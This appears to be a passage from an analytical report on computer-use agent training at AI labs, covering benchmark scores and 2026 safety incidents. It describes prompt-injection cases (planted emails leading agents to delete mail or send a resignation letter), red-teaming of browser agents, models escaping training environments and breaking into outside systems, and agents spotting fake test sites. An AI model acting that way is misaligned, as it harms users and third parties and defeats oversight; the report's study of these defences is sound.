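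Anthropic planned to use what it learned from the pilot to improve both its models and the filters around them. Real users would encounter attacks and unsafe behaviour that internal tests had missed, and Anthropic would train future models to recognise them. For a lab that works this way, delaying a release also delays some of the training, though it is still useful to distinguish the two kinds of delay.

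The first test results gave Anthropic good reason to keep the pilot small. Attacks on the browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email disguised as a security notice led Claude to delete the user's messages.

Anthropic made its clearest statement about RL in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. During training, Anthropic showed Claude simulated web content containing malicious instructions and rewarded it for recognising those instructions and refusing to follow them. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in Anthropic's test, compared with 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The latest safeguards reduced the figure for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%. This training may explain part of the difference between the two models, but Opus 4.5 was also newer and more capable in other ways.

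Anthropic has therefore said that it used RL for one part of using a browser, but this does not show that it rewarded Claude for booking a flight or filling in a form. The training did require simulated web content and a way to score what Claude did with it, which are much of what a lab needs for practice on ordinary tasks. Given its reported spending on practice environments, Anthropic seems likely to have used RL for ordinary tasks too, but this is an inference.

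Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) contains two smaller clues about training. It recommends screenshots of 1280 by 720 pixels, partly because models have seen that size during training. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to click more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus is better at reasoning. Both models had the same limits on image size, so resolution does not explain the difference. Clicking precision apparently does not improve automatically with general ability, which makes it more likely that Anthropic trained for it specifically. Neither clue shows whether Claude learned from recordings or from practice.

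System cards, the safety reports that labs publish with their models, add a little more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists computer use among the areas where the model improved on Claude Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the earlier model's card in *Claude Opus 4.8* and found the usual information about training, unchanged. He also noticed that the model had become somewhat worse at handling prompt injections and at computer-use safety, and guessed that Anthropic had removed some training on these situations because it encouraged dishonesty. If he is right, earlier Claude models had received such training, but he inferred this from test results, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own statement.

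Anthropic moved computer use into its main products. In March, Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced a research preview in which Claude could operate a subscriber's desktop through Claude Code and through Cowork, a product for carrying out tasks on a computer. In August, Mboizi's *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage* (2026) described computer use as production-ready. According to Anthropic's current documentation, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 as its example, developers no longer have to mark their requests as using a beta feature. This change came almost two years after the first public beta in October 2024.

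### Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies

Google offered computer use as a separate Gemini 2.5 model in October 2025 and built it into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026. Even the first release strongly suggests that Google trained for computer use, because a model dedicated to one skill is hard to explain otherwise. Google had probably attempted this before, because its browser agent Project Mariner appeared in December 2024.

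The newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, can operate browsers, desktops and phones. According to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google made it more resistant to prompt injection through adversarial training, in which a model practises against attacks. Like Anthropic's statement, this disclosure is explicit about safety but not about how the model learned to complete tasks.

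The evidence for Amazon is thinner. Its post *Scaling agent reasoning with variations* discusses web agents that click on the wrong thing, misread what a user wants or lose track halfway through a task. Amazon argues that more data would not be enough, because agents also need examples that show how a person's or model's understanding changes as the page changes. Amazon probably trained some agents before forming such detailed views, but the post is undated, so it doesn't show when that training started. Amazon hired Adept's leaders in June 2024, so it had experienced people well before ChatGPT agent came out.

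The only evidence here that Meta has pursued computer-use training is its hiring. Its Muse agent doesn't count as evidence because it finds flights through direct connections to airline systems.

ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Alibaba reach the highest grade. Zhipu's ComputerRL paper appeared a month before ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 report. Alibaba's first paper in the table used recordings of phone tasks, so CUA-Gym is its clearest disclosure of RL on live computer tasks.

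These companies' strong grades reflect their willingness to publish as well as the work itself, and don't necessarily mean they were ahead of the American labs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had used RL for Operator, months before ComputerRL or UI-TARS-2 came out, but it published almost no details. Zhipu and Alibaba worked with university researchers, whose jobs include publishing.

### What a missing disclosure means

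A lab that has not disclosed computer-use training may still have done it. OpenAI described o3's training data in general terms, as coming from the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this description a score of zero for disclosing how OpenAI acquires its data. The description does not mention computer use, yet OpenAI built a version of Operator on o3.

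How much silence should count depends on how often a lab would speak up if it had trained the skill. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a lab has trained it, and expects a lab that has done so to disclose it one time in five. If the lab is silent, the probability that it trained the skill is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

If a lab would disclose computer-use training only one time in five, finding no disclosure lowers the estimate that it did such training only from 50% to 44%. For a lab that usually publishes its methods and would disclose the training four times in five, the estimate would fall to about 17%. The one-in-five figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one for companies that announce a product without describing how they trained it. For those companies, a working product is better evidence than the absence of a paper.

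### From separate models to one general model

OpenAI and Google first offered computer use through a separate model and later built it into a general one. Anthropic built computer use into a general model from the start.

| Company | Separate model | General model with built-in computer use | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | October 2024 | Not applicable |
| OpenAI | January 2025 | March 2026 | 14 months |
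| Google | October 2025 | June 2026 | 8 months |

OpenAI's first Operator model was a specialised version of GPT-4o, and its second was a specialised version of o3. ChatGPT agent covered more kinds of work but was still a separate model. In March 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.4 in *Introducing GPT-5.4* as its first general-purpose model with "native" computer use. According to heise online's *GPT-5.4*, the release combined separate model lines for reasoning, coding and knowledge work, and developers no longer needed an extra model to control a desktop.

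OpenAI and Google apparently had general models that were good at using a computer before they advertised the skill as built in, so the change was less sudden than the labels suggest. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, but OpenAI's earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached 74.0% once it could see screenshots at full resolution. In The Decoder's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.2% on OSWorld and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4%. A launch date can therefore be a poor guide to when computer-use training moved into the main model.

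With a separate computer-use model, a small team can train a copy of a finished model on computer tasks and release it when it is ready. If the copy becomes worse at mathematics or coding, the main model is unaffected. But the lab then has to maintain two models, and the specialised one can fall behind. Operator's developer version still used GPT-4o after the consumer product had moved to o3. Users also combine skills, as OpenAI found when people asked Operator to research a trip and then book it.

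Sun's other reason for having a single agent was that training on research, operating websites or making slides also improved the other two. Similarly, OpenAI attributes GPT-5.4's better computer use to better general visual perception. Such improvements help with computer use even when nobody has trained for it specifically.

Combining skills in a broader model can also weaken some that a specialised predecessor had learned. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT agent with the o3 version of Operator, which had received special safety training. ChatGPT agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages (95% against Operator's 89%). But it resisted fewer attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and pass it on (67% against 75%), and it refused fewer high-stakes financial requests, such as bank transfers (89% against 98%). These figures do not show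 that the product was less safe overall, because they leave out the monitors and other defences around the model, and the new agent had more tools.

In a general model, computer use has to compete for a share of the main training run. The cost of an attempt matters here. If a fraction n of all RL attempts are computer tasks, and each costs k times as much computing power as the average attempt at something else, computer use takes up this share of the total:

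share = nk / (nk + 1 − n)

Suppose that an attempt at a computer task takes three times as much computing power as an attempt at another kind of task. If one attempt in ten is a computer task, computer use takes 25% of the computing power. To keep that share to 10%, the lab would have to limit computer tasks to about one attempt in 28. The factor of three is invented, because no lab has published the real one, but any factor above one puts computer use at a disadvantage when managers compare how much each skill improves per unit of computing power.

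Computer-use training has always competed with other projects for processors and staff, but labs used to be able to start a computer-use run after the main model was finished, or postpone it without delaying anything else. Now the training has to fit the main model's schedule, and a setback in coding could delay the release of better computer use.

The competition is less severe where computer use helps with coding. A coding agent that can see and click can test the website it has built. OpenAI recommended Codex's desktop control for this and for apps that have no API. If Douglas was right that labs put coding first because it was more valuable, that priority also gave them a reason to train computer use by 2026.

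Even so, labs do not treat clicking as the best way to do most work. Anthropic's desktop feature first tries direct connections to services such as Slack and calendars, and takes control of the screen only when it has no other option, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 as excellent at both writing code to operate a browser and using a mouse and keyboard. As more programs offer direct connections, agents will need the screen for fewer tasks, but they will still need it for older and less common software, which gave OpenAI's first computer-use model the most trouble.

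## What benchmark scores show about training effort

Labs disclose little about computer-use training, so outsiders often judge their effort by benchmark scores. On OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks, Anthropic's models went from about 15% in October 2024 to more than 83% in mid-2026, passing the human score of 72.4%. But a score can rise because a lab trained the skill or built a better base model, or because someone changed the test.

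### OSWorld scores by lab

| Date | Model | Lab | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 14.9% | OSWorld |
| January 2025 | Computer-Using Agent | OpenAI | 38.1% | OSWorld |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 62.9% | OSWorld-Verified |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 66.3% | OSWorld-Verified |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 72.5% | OSWorld-Verified |
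| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 75.0% | OSWorld-Verified |
| By June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 76.2% | OSWorld-Verified |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 78.7% | OSWorld-Verified |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 83.4% | OSWorld-Verified |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 86.0% | OSWorld-Verified |

The figures from September 2025 to June 2026 come from gentic.news, Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, CodingFleet and R&D World (2026), which mostly collect scores that labs and other testers have published. The last figure is from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings. Its top entry, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, is a complete agent system that scored 90.2%.

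On 28 July 2025, Xie and colleagues released OSWorld-Verified, a version of OSWorld that fixes tasks users had reported as faulty. They asked developers to compare new scores only with the updated results. The biggest rise in the table is from 38.1% on OSWorld to 62.9% on OSWorld-Verified, so the corrections may account for some of it.

The human score of 72.4% also dates from 2024, before the corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched that score in February 2026. Future Humanism (2026) called GPT-5.4 the first general-purpose model to beat the human score, but it was only the first to beat it by more than a fraction of a point.

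Small differences between top scores mean little. A score of 85% on about 360 tasks has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points either way, if the tasks are treated as a random sample of desktop work.

### What can make a score jump

A few comparisons change one thing and keep the model, or at least the model family, the same.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
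| Better prompt, and up to 50 steps instead of 15 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | 22.0% |
| Size, from 9 to 27 billion parameters | Qwen 3.5 model family | 41.8% | 56.2% |
| Computer-use training added by the ScaleCUA team | Qwen3.5-9B as the starting model | 41.8% | 68.7% |

The first change involved no training. LLM Stats lists the two results as separate benchmarks, *OSWorld Screenshot-only* and *OSWorld Extended*, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only entry on each.

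Training made the largest difference, at about 27 points. The figure is approximate because the starting score comes from Wizwand and the final one from ScaleCUA, which probably used a different set-up. Other entries also suggest that training matters. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small model specialised for operating interfaces, scored 52.3%, while a general Qwen vision model nearly thirty times its size scored 38.1%.

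A large jump in scores can be a sign that a lab decided to train the skill, but the test set-up can also produce misleading jumps. Wizwand lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 8.6% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 20.7%, both from third-party tests. GPT-5.4 then scored 75%. OpenAI probably did not go from almost no ability to better than human in one or two releases, since its first computer-use model had reached 38.1% in January 2025.

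The testers' set-up may not have suited GPT-5.2, or OpenAI may still have been training computer use mainly into a separate model. The scores fit both explanations, but under the second, the rise would help date when OpenAI moved that training into its general model. Set-up certainly mattered for some models. GPT-5.3-Codex did better once it could see full-resolution screenshots, and gentic.news reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% after a repair to its zoom tool and an increase in its output limit per turn.

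Anthropic's rise from 22.0% to 62.9% in eleven months is harder to explain by a better prompt and more steps, because it is almost six times the gain Claude 3.5 Sonnet got from them. Anthropic very probably kept training its models for computer use during 2025, the year Sholto Douglas said labs were putting coding first. The scores don't show how many people or how much computing power Anthropic used for this training.

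### Epoch AI's criticisms of OSWorld

Epoch AI found that many OSWorld tasks barely need a graphical interface. An agent can solve about 15% of the benchmark's tasks using only a terminal, and can rely heavily on Python scripts for a further 30%. Models sometimes downloaded software packages to edit spreadsheets.

A model that solved all of these scriptable tasks and no others would score 45%, more than OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent did, so the early scores did not necessarily require much skill with a graphical interface. The 2026 scores do require that skill if Epoch AI's proportions still hold, because a model that scored 83.4% must have completed at least about 70% of the remaining tasks, even if it solved every scriptable one.

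Several instructions are also ambiguous. Real requests can be too, but the ambiguity lets a model gain points by getting better at guessing what the task's writer wanted.

The test also keeps changing. Its maintainers altered most tasks in the July 2025 update, then rewrote 10% of the instructions before Epoch AI's review. Another 10% of tasks depend on live data from the web. Two models tested a few months apart may therefore have faced different tasks.

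Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, such as wrong answer keys and scoring programs that were too strict or too lenient. If every error counted against the agent, a perfect agent would score about 90%, which would leave models scoring in the mid-80s little room to improve. But lenient scoring passes bad work, so the highest achievable score is unclear.

OSWorld grades only the final state, pass or fail, so its scores also do not show where an agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses AI judges to check each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Common problems across models included misplaced clicks and actions that did not advance the current subgoal. More practice with a mouse might fix the misplaced clicks, so high OSWorld scores do not mean that labs have finished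 basic computer-use training.

### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, released OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 workflows that typically take 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old company portal. It reads the guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and looks up the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency.

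This is close to the job Douglas expected models to do reliably by the end of 2026. In XLANG Lab's tests, agents read the rules and cross-checked the bank charges but could still submit claims with wrong fields or missing documents.

Each workflow has an average of about 27 checkpoints. The strict score counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% on the strict measure and 54.8% on the partial one, and cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks for about $25 each.

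XLANG Lab's figure of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in OSWorld, comes from Claude Opus 4.7 making one call at a time. The number depends on the model as well as the task, since Claude Opus 4.8 made about 190 under the same conditions.

Longer workflows were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in XLANG Lab's comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a task longer than that.

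Even among tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. For example, a person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots may click where the pop-up was a few seconds earlier. XLANG Lab concludes that time horizons based on software tasks, such as METR's, apply only partly to computer use.

### How small errors add up

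The earlier example of a 20-step task showed how small error rates add up. In the same simple model, if an agent gets each step right with probability r and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is

P = rⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 74% of 30-step tasks but only 4% of 318-step tasks. These rates rise a great deal if the agent can recover from mistakes. The next table assumes that it still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs some of them.

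| Mistakes repaired | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 73% |

The same model predicts Claude Opus 4.7's results surprisingly well. It scored 82.8% on OSWorld-Verified, where tasks take about 30 steps. If it were equally reliable per step over 318 steps, its success rate would be

0.828^(318/30) ≈ 13.5%

XLANG Lab measured 13.9%. The close match is partly luck, because task lengths vary and the two benchmarks test different work. But it shows that a model can score over 80% on one benchmark and under 15% on the other with the same reliability at each step.

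The mistakes were different, however. In long workflows, agents mostly failed by losing track of instructions, missing new messages, guessing when they should have asked, or submitting work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

Practice could teach recovery better than recordings can, but practice on workflows this long takes a lot of machine time. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, takes about 75. At 40 minutes each, a training group of eight attempts needs more than five hours of machine time, while a group of eight five-minute rollouts in *CUA-Universe* needs 40 minutes. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 warning about long rollouts applies more to these workflows than to the short tasks in most published RL studies.

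### The 62.6% and 73% scores

In the summer of 2026, several reports seemed to show enormous progress by agents on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reported 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Simular reported 73% for its agent, Sai. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) called Sai's result a "success rate" and inferred that an agent could handle about three-quarters of such tasks without human help.

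Both numbers are partial scores, so the comparable launch figure is 54.8%, not 20.6%. Sai fully completed only about 28% of tasks. Epoch AI uses the strict measure in its chart, but many announcements lead with the partial one. The figures in the next table come from Steel.dev, which tracks results on the benchmark.

| System | Partial score | Strict score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |
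| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google, on offline tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, on offline tasks |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The strict and partial scores can rank systems differently. Sai earned more partial credit than Claude Opus 5 but finished fewer tasks. The strict score matters more to someone who wants to hand over a whole job, while the partial score is more useful for tracking progress because it rises before an agent can finish the job.

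AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first at 41.7%, but that score is not directly comparable with the others. Steel.dev warns that Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading. The next-highest strict score in the table is Meta's 32.0%. An August update to the benchmark also changed some tasks and grading, and OpenAI and Google tested only the tasks that work without internet access.

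Most of these figures come from companies with a stake in the result. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official rankings had not changed since 25 June. Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark, but its tests are more independent, and its results roughly match the labs' own. It measured 62.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, against OpenAI's 62.6%, and 68.3% for Claude Opus 5, against Anthropic's 70.6%.

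Meta tested Muse Spark on a full Ubuntu desktop through its own control software, and the model scored close to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a score would be hard to reach without training for computer use, so this report classifies Meta under implied training, one grade above what its hiring of a Vercept founder could support.

GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest that finding the right place on a screen is only part of using a computer well. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests that skill, Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose less than half as much, from 65.7% for Sol to 72.6% for Astra.

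The newest models came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) emphasises coding, reasoning and vision. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's partial-credit score on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, was 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2's. That lead is weak evidence about computer use, because only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software.

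### OS-Omni and the difference between platforms

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in November on 300 tasks across six platforms, including 12 workflows that combine a desktop with a phone. The models worked from screenshots, and a program checked the final state of each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average across platforms of the nine, at 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. GPT-6 Astra solved 201 tasks in total, one more than Claude Opus 5.5.

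The differences between platforms were much larger than those between the leading models.

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |

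People did about equally well on every platform, so the Apple tasks were not simply harder. Models probably scored lower on them because they had less practice. Linux is free, and a lab can run thousands of copies on ordinary servers. OSWorld and many published training systems use Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Windows needs a licence, and macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware. Models generally scored lower on platforms where practice is harder to set up.

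This is an inference, since no lab has published how much it trains on each platform. Some interface features may also be hard for agents to use, such as the spinning date wheels on a phone. But if lack of practice is the main reason for the gap, scores on Linux benchmarks overstate how well models use computers in general, and labs could close much of the gap by investing in Apple machines.

One limit of OS-Omni is that its tasks take people far less time than OSWorld 2.0's, only 201 seconds each, though they need about 68 steps. Another is that, by default, agents saw only the current screen and their three most recent steps, which makes it harder to keep track of earlier work. That may have contributed to errors such as submitting the same bank transfer twice, or making five travel bookings but duplicating one and leaving out another.

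The set-up may also have hurt the smaller models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed all 48 Linux tasks, although Wizwand lists an earlier Qwen model of the same size at 56.2% on OSWorld-Verified. Longer tasks could explain a large drop, but a score of zero may mean the model and the test software did not work well together.

### Is GUI training a detour?

The case against GUI training is that a language model can write commands directly. A script can change a thousand spreadsheet cells at once with no risk of a misclick. In ComputerRL, programming interfaces alone more than doubled GPT-4o's OSWorld score, which supports this view.

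Agents often avoid the graphical interface when they have a choice. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on OSWorld 2.0 on code, APIs and direct work on files. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% of its effort on programmatic work and 37% on the graphical interface. Across both models, about 33% of tasks involved bypassing the visible interface, for example by reading a web application's internal data through the browser instead of looking it up on the page.

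Earlier models used such shortcuts less readily. The *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* reports results for agents, mostly built on 2025 models, that could use either software tools or the screen. With up to 50 steps, their tool invocation rates ranged from about 11% to 37%. These rates are not directly comparable with XLANG Lab's measure of effort, but they suggest that an agent will not necessarily use a tool it is offered.

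Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much a lab has trained its models to use graphical interfaces, because better coding can raise the scores too. Some developers deliberately let their agents use code. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for instance, gives its agent a command line as well as mouse and keyboard actions for OSWorld 2.0.

Working through code can also cause errors. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a colleague's approval, so it failed too. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 4.7, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison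 cannot show which style is better, but relying mostly on code did not solve the benchmark.

The main reply to the code-first view is that much software can't be operated through code. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Franzen (2026) explained in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that developers don't have to build a separate API integration for every application if an agent can use a screen. TechRadar likewise expected businesses to need fewer custom connections. Both were describing OpenAI's case for its own product, but that case matches David Luan's argument at Adept that hardly any office task can be done from start to finish through APIs alone.

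GUI training is therefore a roundabout way to automate work that an agent can do reliably through code, but not other work. Even where code works, the agent may need to look at the result, because a file can contain the right data and still have a broken layout, so labs have a reason to train both coding and GUI use. The value of further GUI training depends on how much useful work can't be done through code, which neither OSWorld nor its successor measures.

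## Safety limits on training and release, December 2025 to November 2026

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed mainly about when a computer-use agent was safe enough to release. In 2026, safety problems began to interrupt training as well. Both companies paused some reinforcement learning after models reached outside systems without permission, and OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training.

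### Training agents to resist prompt injection

In December 2025 OpenAI described how it defends Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The company called prompt injection a long-term security problem that, like online scams, is unlikely ever to disappear.

OpenAI trained a second language model to attack its browser agent. The attacker writes a malicious instruction and submits it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the instruction and tries again. RL rewards the attacker for attacks that work, so it gets better at finding them. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent to resist the successful attacks.

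In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. After the retraining, the agent noticed the planted instructions and warned the user.

This defence requires a lab to do more computer-use training. The attacker needs a working browser agent to practise against, every trial uses a rollout, and the lab has to repeat the process as attackers find new methods.

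### How often attacks succeed

Coding agents have been easier to protect than agents that operate a graphical interface. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded in a coding test, even when the attacker had 200 attempts and the model had no extra safeguards. When Claude operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With up to 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

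If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 24 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success. The figure after 200 attempts was much lower, which means that some scenarios were far harder to attack than others. The test may also have been small. The two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, which would mean the safeguards protected only three more scenarios. Neither figure can be compared with the 1.4% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, because the tests differed.

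Other labs have published less comparable information. OpenAI gave rates for Operator and ChatGPT agent on its own sets of attacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also disclosed that a US government team had found a way to take over the computer ChatGPT agent was using. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking of the agent and worked about half the time. That rate is for one sophisticated attack and does not show how often attacks in general succeed.

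Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company tests its browser agent. Engineers can plant instructions in a page's text, images or hidden button labels at any point in a task. A coding agent can also read malicious text, but an agent on the open web encounters far more material from strangers. The Claude results suggest that security gave labs a stronger reason to hold back computer-use products than coding products.

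### The pauses of 2026

| When | Company | What it paused or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments, for about a month |
| July and August | OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
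| October | Anthropic | Live internet access in all internal evaluations |

In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first responded by stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

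Training on coding may therefore have resumed before training on computer use, which often needs websites. This is an inference, because OpenAI did not say in what order it resumed training on particular skills.

As of 18 August, the largest RL run OpenAI had planned was still on hold, and the company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also begun monitoring all RL with tools for its stronger models, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Every computer-use attempt involves tools, so monitoring increases the computing power that computer-use training needs relative to mathematics training without tools. It affects the comparison with coding less, because coding also needs monitoring.

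Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk RL environments while it built a program to detect attempts to escape them. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic did not list the paused environments. Cybersecurity tasks seem the most likely, given where the incidents happened, though computer-use tasks with internet access could also have counted as higher risk.

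OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, a research model got out of its closed training environment and gained limited internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Any computer-use RL on those models must have stopped too. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

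In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These incidents are more relevant to computer use than the cybersecurity tests are, because an agent learning to use websites has to practise submitting forms and pressing buttons, and a mistake on a live site can affect other people.

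### Practising on a copy of the web

OpenAI removed live internet access from frontier training before the September pause. Its statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), described an "offline world", a stored version of the web where models "can still learn to browse, search, and use applications". Agents keep their browsers and computer-use tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation".

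OpenAI acknowledged that live internet access is useful for teaching models to browse and use the web, as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports from the same announcement. The company had apparently relied on it in 2025, when websites sometimes went down while ChatGPT agent was training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI still considered training without live access the responsible approach.

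OpenAI has not said how much harder the rule makes computer-use training. The effect probably depends on the task. An agent learning to look up a fact can use a stored page, but one learning to book a flight needs an imitation site built to respond to its choices, remember what it has entered and update the number of available seats. Frontier labs can afford to buy such sites, though vendors' versions can be buggy.

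Google says it built thousands of simulated websites to test auto browse, the agent in its Chrome browser. A person describes what a user should be able to do on a site. One AI agent turns this into a specification, another writes the code, and others click through the site looking for faults. Fixing one fault sometimes introduces another, so the checks have to continue after each fix. Auto browse sees the real site's address, but a local server supplies the simulated version.

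Infobae's *Google crea un internet aislado y realista* (2026) describes Google's simulated web as a place for both training and evaluation, and reports that the company can run thousands of safety tests a day on it. Google presents it mainly as a testing ground, but its engineers refer to "the tasks that we train our agents to handle" on well-known websites and write that both training and evaluation require thousands of actions across hundreds of sites. These statements change Google's classification from implied to stated training for browser use, although the company does not specify RL.

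Google avoided the live web partly because it changes constantly, which makes tests hard to repeat. An agent could also do harm there. Labs therefore have good reasons to use simulated sites even without a safety rule, and OpenAI's restriction may have sped up a move to them that was already under way. The CUA-Gym team had already used imitation web applications, and Anthropic had trained its first computer-use model offline.

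### When the copy is not convincing

An agent may also behave differently on a simulated site if it suspects a test. Google found that agents often notice small signs that a site is fake, such as pages that seem static or unfinished. In training, a model could therefore learn habits that earn rewards only on imitation sites, though this is an inference, since Google discusses the problem only for tests.

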